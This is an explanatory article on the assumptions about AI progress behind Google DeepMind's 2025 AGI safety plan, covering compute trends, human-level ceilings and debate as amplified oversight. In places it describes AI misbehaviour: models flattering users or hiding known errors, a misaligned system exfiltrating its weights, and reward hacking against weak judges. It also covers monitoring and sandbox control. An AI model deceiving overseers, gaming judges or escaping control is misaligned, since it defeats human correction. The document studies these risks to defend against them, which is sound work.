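# The assumptions about AI progress behind Google DeepMind's 2025 AGI safety plan

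## The 2025 plan and the assumptions it states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is one of several companies trying to build it. On 2 April 2025, the company published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a 145-page paper on how it intends to keep such systems from doing catastrophic damage. The paper covers the technical side of that problem: which tests to run, how to train a model, and how to limit the damage if the training goes wrong. Its thirty authors include Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company and its chief AGI scientist.

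Shah and colleagues call their work a research agenda, "a roadmap rather than a solution", and expect to revise it as evidence comes in. In the company's announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) present it as a starting point for discussion with the rest of the industry. In Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), Legg said that the paper offers no single sufficient step but also no reason for despair, and that society should regulate AGI. Shah and colleagues leave regulation aside, though they concede that governance is "equally if not more important" than technical measures, since an attacker blocked by one developer's safeguards will use a model from another developer that has none.

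### Severe harm and Exceptional AGI

For most risks of a new technology, the authors favour an "observe and mitigate" strategy, in which developers release the technology in stages, watch what goes wrong, and tighten the rules in response. That strategy fails for severe harm, which they define as an incident consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, because even the first incident would be too damaging to wait for. They cite the Manhattan Project as a precedent. Its scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis.

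The plan leaves the exact threshold of harm open. A fatal crash of a self-driving car falls below it, since human drivers cause fatal crashes regularly, and the permanent destruction of humanity lies well above it. According to the plan, society, not Google DeepMind, should decide which harms in between count. Readers therefore cannot tell from the definition alone whether a week-long regional blackout, for example, would qualify.

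The plan describes capability using the levels of AGI that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. It targets the fourth level, Exceptional AGI, which Morris and colleagues called "Virtuoso". A system at this level matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In *45*, a July 2025 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan put an objection to Samuel Albanie, one of the paper's core contributors. The bar looks low, he said, because anyone who learns the basics of juggling already juggles better than 99% of people. Albanie answered that the comparison group contains only adults who have the skill in question, such as fluent, literate adults for English writing, or perhaps people who can keep three balls in the air for juggling. The level serves as an illustration, since different severe harms require different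 capabilities and no single level marks the point where danger begins.

### Four areas of risk

Shah and colleagues sort possible harms by what drives them, because the remedy depends on the driver.

- Misuse: a user deliberately directs the AI to cause harm against the developer's intent, for example by having it help with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the AI system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. It might give confident answers that survive human scrutiny although it has the information that they are wrong.
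- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing it. An AI agent that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance. (The company's announcement calls these "accidents".)
- Structural risks: harm comes out of the interaction of many people, organizations and AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it. A gradual transfer of political and economic decisions to machines is an example.

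The word "knowingly" has a technical meaning here. A system "knows" a reason for its output if the reason is present in the system or its training, so that one could in principle predict it from there, even if the system cannot put it into words. A model that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has therefore made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral, while a model that flatters users because its training rewarded flattery is misaligned. The areas still overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) out of the company.

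The plan covers only misuse and misalignment in full. The authors set mistakes aside because they involve no adversary, and because ordinary safety engineering (testing, staged release, automatic checks on dangerous actions) already makes severe harm from human mistakes very unlikely. They name two exceptions, military uses and research that accidentally discovers a harmful technology. They leave out structural risks because each one tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution, which a single AI developer is badly placed to supply.

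### Measures against misuse

The work starts with capability testing. Staff model who might want to cause severe harm and what help from an AI would enable them to do it, then derive a capability threshold from that. They measure models against the threshold with stand-in tasks, because it would be unethical to test whether an amateur with a chatbot can actually build a bioweapon. The stand-ins include multiple-choice questions, tasks that a model attempts with software tools, and trials of how much a model helps human participants.

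A test is only informative if the testers bring out the model's full ability. Doing this is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or more computation when the model runs. Shah and colleagues cite one team that improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times this way. Developers cannot test continuously, so they set the warning level below the dangerous one, leaving a margin called the safety buffer.

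Once a model has a dangerous capability, the aim is to keep that capability from people who would abuse it. Developers can train the model to refuse harmful requests and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. In theory they could remove the capability, but the authors say this has so far proved elusive. They can also monitor the model's use to detect and stop attempts at abuse, and restrict risky functions to vetted users. They must secure the weights against theft, because a thief could remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Another measure, societal readiness, uses AI to strengthen society's defenses, for instance by patching infrastructure software quickly.

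Red teams then attack these safeguards. They get advantages that a real attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of the defenses, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might make. The results serve as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given use. The argument can be that the model is too weak to cause the harm, but for a stronger model it has to be that the safeguards hold. Google DeepMind puts this part of the plan into practice through its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that ties security and deployment measures to tested capability levels.

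### Two lines of defense against misalignment

The first line of defense is to train a model that pursues the intended goals. Training needs someone who can tell good outputs from bad ones, which gets hard when the model is better than its judges. Dragan and colleagues recall in the announcement that even Go experts did not at first see how good one move by the company's program AlphaGo was. The proposed remedy is amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge outputs they could not judge unaided. In debate, the standard example, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. The aim is a judgment as good as that of a person who understood all of the system's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect.

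Such judgments are expensive, so the authors want to train on them efficiently, for example by using written critiques instead of scores alone. They call this step guiding model behavior. Robust training then exposes the model to more situations, especially ones where it fails, so that it also behaves well in new ones. Only this line of defense makes bootstrapping possible, in which an aligned system helps align its more capable successor.

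The second line of defense rests on the assumption that some of this will fail. It treats the model like an untrusted employee, with limited permissions, logged actions and a sealed-off computing environment. In the tiered monitoring, a lightweight system checks everything and passes suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable one that uses more resources, up to full amplified oversight. To test the arrangement, a red team prompts or fine-tunes the model to attempt a harmless proxy for real damage and records how far it gets.

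Several research areas support both lines. Models that estimate their own uncertainty help to choose training cases and decide when a monitor should escalate. Safer design patterns give up some performance for safety, for example by making a system check with its user before an irreversible step. Interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained model, might one day expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, but the authors admit that it could not yet do this. In alignment stress tests, a red team tries to disprove an assumption behind an alignment plan.

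### Why the plan needs assumptions

Shah and colleagues mostly chose empirical safety methods, which have flaws but which developers could use sooner than the alternatives. Other methods could offer robust theoretical guarantees across many kinds of AI system, but it is unclear whether researchers can finish them in time. Shah and colleagues still recommend investing in slower work, such as formal methods and the theory of agents, but leave it out of the plan.

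Defending that choice requires some view of how AI will develop. If dangerous systems were certain to be fifty years away, the slow methods would look much better. Amplified oversight produces a training signal, which is of little use for a system that does not learn. The authors also face what they call an evidence dilemma. Precautions against severe harm have to come before clear evidence of the danger, so some of them will turn out to be useless or even counterproductive. They compromise by working on risks whose enabling capabilities they can foresee and postponing the rest, which is prudent only if the postponed capabilities will not arrive suddenly.

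### The five assumptions and how they interlock

Section 3 of the paper sets out these beliefs.

1. Developers will keep building the most advanced AI within the current paradigm, that is, by learning and search, with growing compute and data and better algorithms.
2. AI capability will not stop advancing when it reaches the level of the most capable people.
3. Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, and arrival by 2030 is plausible.
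4. AI that automates research could help to produce better AI, which would automate more research, so that progress accelerates.
5. General AI capability will show no large jumps relative to its inputs, meaning computation, data and research effort.

The paper's extended abstract lists only four assumptions. It includes the current paradigm as a condition within the assumption about human-level capability, while Section 3 lists it first, as a separate assumption. The difference matters for judging what could upset the plan because, according to the paper, Google DeepMind would have to fundamentally reconsider its approach if a new paradigm replaced the current one.

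The assumptions depend on each other. If current methods continue and may produce very capable systems by 2030, safety measures have to fit the way companies already train models, so DeepMind aims for an "anytime" approach that developers can put in place quickly. If those systems can also surpass people, human supervisors alone will not be enough, so DeepMind relies on AI to help with oversight.

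Acceleration complicates the fifth assumption. If AI systems take over much of AI research, progress that now takes years might happen in far less time, and an assumption of steady monthly progress would be useless. The authors therefore assume that progress is approximately continuous relative to inputs, including research done by AI, and make no claim about its speed in calendar time. Under this definition, a surge in capability that follows a matching surge in automated research does not count as a jump.

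Filan saw a practical problem with this, because the plan relies on testing and correcting safety measures as capability grows, and people need time to run experiments and think about the results. If progress accelerated, the company might have to reassess its safeguards every three days, and then every day and a half. Albanie replied that the company would have to reassess at ever shorter intervals, that AI systems would by then do much of the safety work, and that development would have to stop if nobody could establish enough confidence to continue. To work under acceleration, the plan therefore needs accurate measurements of how much research the company's models can do and a company willing to halt, as well as continuity.

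Albanie contributed mostly to the paper's section on assumptions. He told Filan that several of these assumptions had been implicit in the team's research, and that writing them down forced him to ask what evidence supported them and when the team should abandon them. He gave continuity as an example of a belief that is easy to state loosely in conversation but harder to defend in detail. The exercise also led him to give more weight to scenarios of rapid acceleration and to move more of his research toward them.

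He dated the drafting to late 2024, and the text supports this. The plan quotes a forecast from late October 2024 in support of short timelines, and its example of a general system approaching expert performance is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model. The discussion of economic growth does cite a few studies from early 2025. Most of the evidence behind the five assumptions is therefore about two years old as of October 2026.

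## The assumption that deep learning at scale continues

Section 3 of the plan opens with the assumption that developers will keep making AI more capable in much the way they do now. Shah and colleagues call this approach the current paradigm and define it by three founding ideas. Developers scale up computation and data. They turn those resources into capability through learning, in which a system adjusts itself to examples or feedback, and search, in which it generates many candidate moves or answers and keeps the best. They also invent algorithms that get more out of the same computation and data.

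Large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text, are one example of these ideas. Another is AlphaGo, which combined trained neural networks with a search through possible future moves. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is central to both. The definition also includes the tools and surrounding software that turn a model into an agent.

### How much the definition covers

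Albanie told Filan that the assumption would still hold if AI developers gave up the transformer, the network design behind current LLMs. He sees the transformer as a natural continuation of convolutional networks, because it builds in fewer guesses about the data and relies more on computation, and a further step in that direction would still fit. Even gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers little by little to reduce its errors, could be replaced. Evolutionary search, which generates variants and keeps the successful ones, would fit because it is still learning and search. Emulations of human brains would not fit, nor would expert systems, which are programs whose rules people write by hand.

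Albanie called this one of the looser assumptions in the plan. Filan pointed out that a looser assumption is easier to believe but justifies less research. He gave the example of an ideal Bayesian agent, which reasons by probability theory and improves with more computation. Such an agent might satisfy the definition and still not suit the plan's safety measures. Albanie said the team would have to heavily revisit some components, because they think about alignment in terms of how machine learning trains a model. Filan replied that some research on oversight started from a Bayesian view of learning, and Albanie partly agreed.

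*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, defines the current paradigm more narrowly than the 2025 plan does. It describes the paradigm as training large transformers on human-made data, followed by several stages of fine-tuning, and counts completely new architectures or optimization procedures as a paradigm shift. Albanie, Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers. Replacing gradient descent with something quite different would be a paradigm shift under the 2026 definition but probably not under the 2025 one. Because the 2025 plan promises a fundamental rethink only after a paradigm change, its authors could wait too long if they kept to its looser definition.

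### Two objections and six claims

Shah and colleagues name two objections that would refute the assumption if they were true. One is that the current paradigm will hit a wall, so that progress slows to a crawl before AI becomes capable of severe harm. They answer it with three claims:

1. Growth in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency has driven AI progress over the long run.
2. These inputs can plausibly keep growing at their recent rates for another five years.
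3. That growth will continue to bring meaningful gains in capability.

The other objection is that a new paradigm will replace the current one. The answer again consists of three claims:

4. The current paradigm has a large head start in expertise and capital.
5. As long as it delivers progress, there is less reason to invest in alternatives.
6. No mature alternative shows anything like the same promise.

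The evidence is strongest on what drove past progress. Shah and colleagues cite Kaplan and colleagues (2020), who found that the prediction error of language models falls smoothly as computation grows. The error follows a power law. It is proportional to C^(−α), where C is the computation and α is a small positive number. Each further 10% cut in the error therefore requires multiplying the computation by the same factor. Steady progress needs exponential growth in inputs, so much of the argument depends on how fast those inputs grow.

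According to Sevilla and Roldán (2024), the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which means algorithms became 2.8 times as efficient each year. Multiplying the two rates shows that effective compute, which counts a doubling of efficiency as a doubling of computation, grew about 11-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues get nearly the same figure by combining the effects of cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms, and round it down to ten. They warn that the uncertainties in these factors also compound.

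Few technologies have grown as fast as AI compute. Mobile phone use doubled each year at its fastest, and genome sequencing grew 3.3-fold a year. To show that the growth of compute can continue, Shah and colleagues rely on a feasibility study by Sevilla and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. Sevilla and colleagues checked four possible bottlenecks for a training run in 2030 of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer), about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4.

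- Power: the run would need data center campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts, which they expect the United States to be able to supply. Developers could also spread a run over several sites.
- Chips: they project enough capacity for one run to use the equivalent of 100 million H100s, Nvidia's data center chip, but with wide uncertainty.
- Data: online text keeps growing, and developers can add images, audio and video.
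- Latency: each training step takes some minimum time, because data has to pass through all the layers of the network and back. Developers can process more data per step, but not without limit. Sevilla and colleagues do not expect this to prevent the run.

Even if a training run is feasible, someone still has to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for it. Shah and colleagues argue that the incentive is the enormous market for automating work, since labor compensation makes up more than half of world GDP. They argue least for the claim that more inputs will keep producing more capability. They infer it from the track record and say it has "reasonable support", a weaker rating than they give the other two claims about inputs.

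Shah and colleagues' evidence against a new paradigm is mostly that people have committed heavily to the current one. The cost of training the leading models rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024. Nvidia grew about thirtyfold in five years. Coursera, an online education company, counted 6.8 million enrollments in its AI courses in 2023. Much of that hardware and skill would be worth less under a different approach. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that rising costs also make cheaper alternatives more attractive, but they still expect the current paradigm to keep the vast majority of research money. They concede that their search for rival paradigms is not decisive, since history contains many paradigm shifts.

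All of this covers about five years. Albanie told Filan that the team chose 2030 partly because Epoch's study ran to that year, and that it would very probably revise the plan before then. Filan suggested a cruder check, using Laplace's rule for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. If the current paradigm has lasted 12 years, the chance that it ends in any given year is roughly one in 12. At that rate, it has about a 65% chance of lasting another five years. The calculation leaves out what we know about chips and investment, and Filan meant it only as an illustration. Still, it implies roughly a one-in-three chance of a paradigm change by 2030, which is much higher than the six claims suggest.

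### Compute growth since the plan

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, seemed to contradict the trend within months. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5. Until then, each new generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. The news site Transformer calculates in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining alone if it had followed that pattern. The smaller amount of computation it used seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead.

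Epoch AI has a more mundane explanation. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then refine it in post-training, using selected examples and feedback on its answers. Most LLMs used to get about 100 times more computation in pretraining than in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers learned to use far more post-training effectively. This produced reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. By Epoch's rough estimate, the new methods allow a developer to cut pretraining tenfold without losing performance. A company could spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training and match a model that had cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Scaling up post-training on a model the size of GPT-4.5 would also have required experiments and training data that OpenAI didn't have time for.

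The episode weakens the plan's figures more than its assumption. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times as much computation as GPT-4, even though the largest training runs grew fivefold a year. The largest models were no longer reliably the best, so the growth rate of the largest runs no longer measured the main input to the best models. But post-training is also learning, and the effort went into making better use of computation, which the definition explicitly includes. OpenAI also did not cut back overall. Epoch AI puts its spending on research compute at roughly $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of the company's compute in 2024 went into experiments, which are not counted in the figure for a final training run.

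Epoch AI did not expect developers to keep getting large gains from small increases in post-training compute. By one estimate, they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, and at that pace it would soon take up a large part of the whole compute budget. This seems to have happened, as Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training have begun to match and overtake pretraining in compute use. Once post-training uses that much compute, expanding it further requires a large increase in total compute, so progress again depends on such increases or on better algorithms.

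Epoch AI's September 2025 report *What will AI look like in 2030?* projects training runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP on computing clusters that cost over $100 billion, close to the projection in the earlier feasibility study. Epoch considers several reasons why growth might slow and finds none compelling. It thinks power is unlikely to become a bottleneck before 2028, and that developers could then turn to solar panels with batteries or to off-grid gas plants. Public human-written text should suffice until at least 2027, after which developers would rely more on model-generated data. The spending makes sense only if AI companies' revenues keep growing at their recent rate.

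Google DeepMind commissioned that report, although Epoch AI states that the conclusions are its authors' own. The plan had already taken its main feasibility study from Epoch, so the newer report, which continues the same approach, is not independent confirmation. Genewein and colleagues, who are researchers at Google DeepMind, sound less sure. They consider it possible that growth continues without major obstacles to the end of the decade, but think that it "may equally be the case" that the current paradigm reaches its limits by then. They also say that progress could slow because research gets harder, or because people deliberately slow it after accidents or a public backlash.

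### Where the algorithmic gains come from

The eight-month halving time makes algorithmic progress look like a separate input that grows as researchers have new ideas. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that progress. Ho and colleagues had estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes, including the switch to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain at small scale, although multiplying the separate estimates would have predicted 21.7-fold.

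They then repeated the comparison at different scales and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older network design for language, grew as scale increased. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extrapolated the gap to a factor of 352 at 2023 training budgets. A better division of computation between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling, added a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted added a factor of 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360, and the transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

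If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from growing computation, which brought out the strengths of a few old ones. A shortage of power or chips would then slow algorithmic progress too, and a limit on scaling would be harder to get around than the plan suggests. Shah and colleagues partly allow for this, because they expect algorithms to keep improving at the old rate only if compute and data also keep growing at their old rates.

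Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a long way, though, from models with at most 29 million parameters to a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They did not test better data or innovations after 2023, such as reasoning models. Genewein and colleagues take the opposite view of past efficiency gains, attributing them mostly to many small improvements that add up. A direct test would require carefully tuned LSTMs at a far larger scale, which Gundlach and colleagues consider computationally infeasible.

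### The case for another paradigm

*From AGI to ASI* reports and shares a fairly broad consensus that pretraining, fine-tuning and longer reasoning will not by themselves lead to human-level AGI. Missing pieces include a much larger working memory, continual learning after release, and reliable decisions in interactive environments. The paper regards these as evolutions of the current paradigm, since large research communities already work on them with the biggest models. They surely also fit the 2025 plan's looser definition. Such changes can still undermine a safety measure. For example, if a model keeps learning after release, the tests its developer ran beforehand describe an earlier version of it.

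Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute who has studied the brain for years, argues that LLMs will level off before they become truly dangerous, according to Shapira in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*. He expects the threat to come from "brain-like AGI" based on actor-critic reinforcement learning. In this method, one part of a system chooses actions while another predicts the reward they will bring, and the system learns from the difference between the predicted and actual reward. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) returns to a scenario he associates with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a small team builds an unimpressive system that improves itself to superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little compute.

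The six claims are weakest against this scenario. A head start in capital protects the current paradigm only against rivals that need capital. The lack of a visible competitor is weak evidence that none will emerge if the competitor would look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeded. One can reply that, with so much money at stake, someone would already have found such a method. Lucrative breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, although some do, such as putting wheels on suitcases.

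The predicted plateau has not yet appeared. Genewein and colleagues mention, among other recent results, that AI systems autonomously found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that LLMs will level off well before they become dangerous, but it does not rule out that a different and more powerful method could emerge.

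Byrnes's brain-like AGI might not violate the assumption as the plan defines it. It learns from a reward signal, so developers would still need a way to tell good actions from bad ones, but it does not need enormous scale. This would weaken the misuse measures most, because Shah and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear in the leading models of a few central developers. If a small team could build a dangerous system on modest hardware, restrictions on those models would not keep the capability from anyone.

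### From learning to oversight

The measures against misalignment follow almost directly from this assumption. Training makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned a good score. If evaluators give a harmful action a good score, they teach the system to do harm. Developers therefore need to score actions accurately, even those the evaluators could not have thought of themselves, and they look to amplified oversight for this.

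A company might train an agent to repair software. A reviewer who only runs the usual tests will reward a patch that passes them but opens a security hole. A second copy of the model, trained to criticize the patch, may point out the hole so the reviewer can mark the patch down. But such a review takes time and computation, so the company cannot repeat it for every patch the agent writes after release. It also covers only situations that came up in training, so if the agent practiced on software for online shops, nobody has judged how it handles software for hospital records.

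Most of the remaining program addresses two limits of the signal. The plan needs robust training because the signal covers too few situations, and tiered monitoring because the signal takes too many resources to use everywhere. Uncertainty estimates help with both limits.

Scoring an expert system's outputs would not change its behavior until a programmer rewrote its rules. If AI shifted to such systems, a sandbox, logs and limited permissions would remain more useful than protecting the weights. They can help control almost any program, whereas protecting the weights helps only if a system has weights and its abilities are stored in them.

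### A stall and a paradigm change

Of the two objections, Shah and colleagues treat a change of paradigm as the more serious for safety. If progress stalls, much of their research will lose its relevance, but so will the danger it addresses, and the plan will fail "relatively gracefully". If another paradigm takes over, capability may keep growing while many of the plan's measures no longer apply. They also have weaker evidence against this second outcome, consisting of a few signs of commitment and a search that found no rival paradigm.

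The failure is graceful only if progress stops before AI can cause severe harm, which depends on the price of using AI as well as the ability of the best model. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, even without further breakthroughs, better hardware and algorithms would cut the computing cost of a given AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. An attack that only a government could afford at the start of a stall might become affordable to a criminal gang before the stall ended, so developers would still need safeguards against misuse.

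A stall could also bring about the paradigm change. The argument that researchers have little reason to look for alternatives holds only while the current paradigm keeps producing progress, and Genewein and colleagues expect true paradigm shifts to come mainly in response to a ceiling. If progress slowed to a crawl in 2028 and a company cut its safety research because the danger seemed to have passed, it would be making the cuts just when its competitors had the strongest reason to try something new.

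## The assumption that capability does not stop at human level

Shah and colleagues' second assumption is that there is no "human ceiling", so AI will keep improving at a task after it matches the most capable person at that task. Without this assumption, AI could level off at the ability of the people whose text and judgments it learns from, even if the current paradigm keeps producing progress. Shah and colleagues argue that AI already performs some tasks at a superhuman level and that AI systems are becoming more general, and they say they know of no principled reason why progress would stop at parity with people. Filan, who questioned Albanie at length about the current paradigm, did not object to this assumption.

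The assumption applies task by task, so a system could surpass every chemist at predicting reactions and still plan a week's work badly. The danger doesn't depend entirely on this assumption. Shah and colleagues point out that AI with only human abilities, running at much larger scale and speed, could produce results that people cannot.

### Chess and the advantage of a clear winner

The plan's best-measured example is chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and chess programs have improved ever since. By 2024 the strongest had an Elo rating of 3643. The highest rating a person has ever reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. The Elo formula turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score, in which a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Here the difference is 761 points, so the program's expected score is

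1 / (1 + 10^(−761/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.0125) ≈ 0.988

or 98.8 points from 100 games. Shah and colleagues call this an expected win rate, although some of those points could come from draws. The figure is also only an illustration, because the two ratings come from separate lists. Chess programs earn theirs against other programs and Carlsen earned his against people, and Elo ratings only predict results reliably among players whom games connect. Nobody doubts that the program is better.

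Chess is an unusually easy case, though. The rules determine the winner, so nobody has to play better than the program to see how good it is. The rules also supply a perfect training signal, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result, as AlphaGo's successors did without studying any human games. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has a similar advantage because laboratory measurements show how accurate each prediction was.

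A business strategy or a research plan has no automatic check, so people have to judge it. If they can't tell a brilliant plan from a merely plausible one, they can't measure or reward superhuman planning. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) observe in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that AI lags in fields such as creative writing and experimental design, where programs cannot easily check the results.

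### General systems since o1

The second claim concerns systems that can do many things. The plan describes progress from GPT-3, which could translate and do basic arithmetic, to o1, which ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and placed among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying test for the national Mathematical Olympiad. o1 also beat people with PhDs on a set of graduate-level science questions. These results provide little evidence about capability beyond expert level.

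By 2026, general systems had gone further. Elasky and colleagues describe language models that rival the best people in fields where a program can check the answers. When they looked for tests in such fields for their own experiments, they found that most were too easy for current models or had unreliable answer keys. General systems had therefore reached the level where progress would stop if human ability were a ceiling, but they were not clearly past it.

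Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Readers can then be sure that a proof is valid even if they could never have found it themselves, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Experts have to check a proof written in ordinary prose. So if general AI systems surpass people, the evidence will be clearest where machines can check the answers and weakest for work that only people can judge.

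### What a failed search can show

For their third claim, Shah and colleagues looked for principled arguments that progress will stop at human level and found none. They call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal". They add that superhuman systems often use methods quite unlike human ones, and that capability has risen with computation, which can still grow.

If a search finds no good argument that AI capability will stop at human level, how much that counts depends on whether the search would have found one if it existed. People have argued about machine intelligence for decades, so a simple proof of a ceiling would probably be well known by now, but a more complicated obstacle could easily have been missed.

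Capability might stop near human level in fields such as business strategy, where training depends on human judgment more than it does in chess. Language models learn from human text, and developers then reward the answers that people prefer. If both the examples and the judges are human, training may do little to push a model far beyond the best human work. This is a reason to expect slower progress in some fields, but it does not establish a ceiling. People can often recognize a better answer than they could have produced, and one model can combine skills that no single person has. Amplified oversight, the plan's main safety measure, would also help make the assumption true if it works, because it would give developers better judgments to train on.

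The plan doesn't depend heavily on the third claim, because the assumption is a basis for planning, not a forecast. Shah and colleagues treat superhuman capability as "a serious possibility to prepare for". If they are wrong, they will have wasted some research money. If they relied on a ceiling at human level that turned out not to exist, their supervisors would be unable to judge the systems they were training. Even without a barrier in principle, progress could still stall near human level because developers ran out of data or money.

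### A debate about a contract

People alone cannot reliably judge systems that surpass them, so the plan relies on amplified oversight, and eventually on AI to do most safety research. Google DeepMind intends to focus on debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018.

The plan gives the example of an AI that writes a legal contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need so long to check it that a reliable verdict on a single draft would be prohibitively expensive. In a debate, a second copy of the model tries to find a flaw. It might point out that a definition on page 40 and a termination clause on page 2,900 together allow a supplier to end the contract without paying. The first copy might reply that a third clause closes the gap. The lawyer judging the debate then has to read three short passages instead of the whole contract. If the lawyer accepts the objection,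 the critic gets the reward and the drafter does not, so training gives the drafter an incentive to leave no loopholes.

Debate works only if it is harder to get away with a lie than to refute one. For example, a dishonest debater might interpret a clause differently in different lines of argument. Cross-examination is meant to prevent this by letting the opponent erase the debater's memory of the current argument, ask it what the clause means, and hold it to the answer.

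Obfuscated arguments are harder to deal with. In these, a debater breaks its claim into many smaller claims, one of which is false, but neither side knows which. If the drafter defends the contract with 500 claims and the critic can only guess which one fails, the judge has nothing useful to check. A 2025 protocol called prover-estimator debate is designed to reduce this risk, but it has not yet been shown to work with real models and judges.

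Theory suggests that the judge may need to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a computation of s simple logical steps. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other points to a step it says is wrong. The judge reads the position of that step, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then its two inputs and claimed result, which take three more. The judge therefore reads 23 bits for a computation of about a million steps (2²⁰) and 43 bits for one of about a trillion (2⁴⁰).

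The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, a judge who never makes a mistake, and a question with an exact definition. The question of whether a contract serves a client's intentions has no such definition. The result also measures how much the judge reads, not how hard the material is to understand, so a lawyer shown the right three clauses could still misjudge them.

Debate is also limited because it brings out only the reasons a model can put into words, and some good decisions may rest on statistical patterns that have no short explanation. Interpretability might one day help by showing whether the drafter's stated reason for a clause matches the computation that produced it. A red team could also stress-test the debate by training a model to hide loopholes on purpose and counting how many the debate uncovers. If many got through, the developer would know that the oversight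 had failed, but a good result would cover only the kinds of loopholes the red team had managed to create.

### Experiments with weaker judges

To imitate oversight of a superhuman system, researchers either hide information from the judge or use a weaker model as the judge. Both methods have drawbacks, because a judge who lacks information can still reason as well as before, and a weak model may be unable to follow the arguments at all. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that when they hid no information from the weak model, debate did not significantly outperform asking that model for its own answer.

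Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic does help. They paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and on logic puzzles with coloured grids. The judge decided whether the stronger model's answer was correct after hearing either that model's defense alone or both the defense and a critic. In three of five pairings, the critic raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. A single critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

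A critic could help even a much weaker judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles on its own and Gemini 3 Flash only 12.5%, yet with Pro as critic, Flash's score as judge rose by 14 points. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the paper acknowledges, but it is plausible that a critic helps only if its objections are usually right and the judge checks them.

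Training is a harder test, because a model gradually learns to exploit its judge's mistakes, a practice called reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), a Google DeepMind team that included Shah, studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on competition-style math problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward and the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when a program rewarded correct answers directly.

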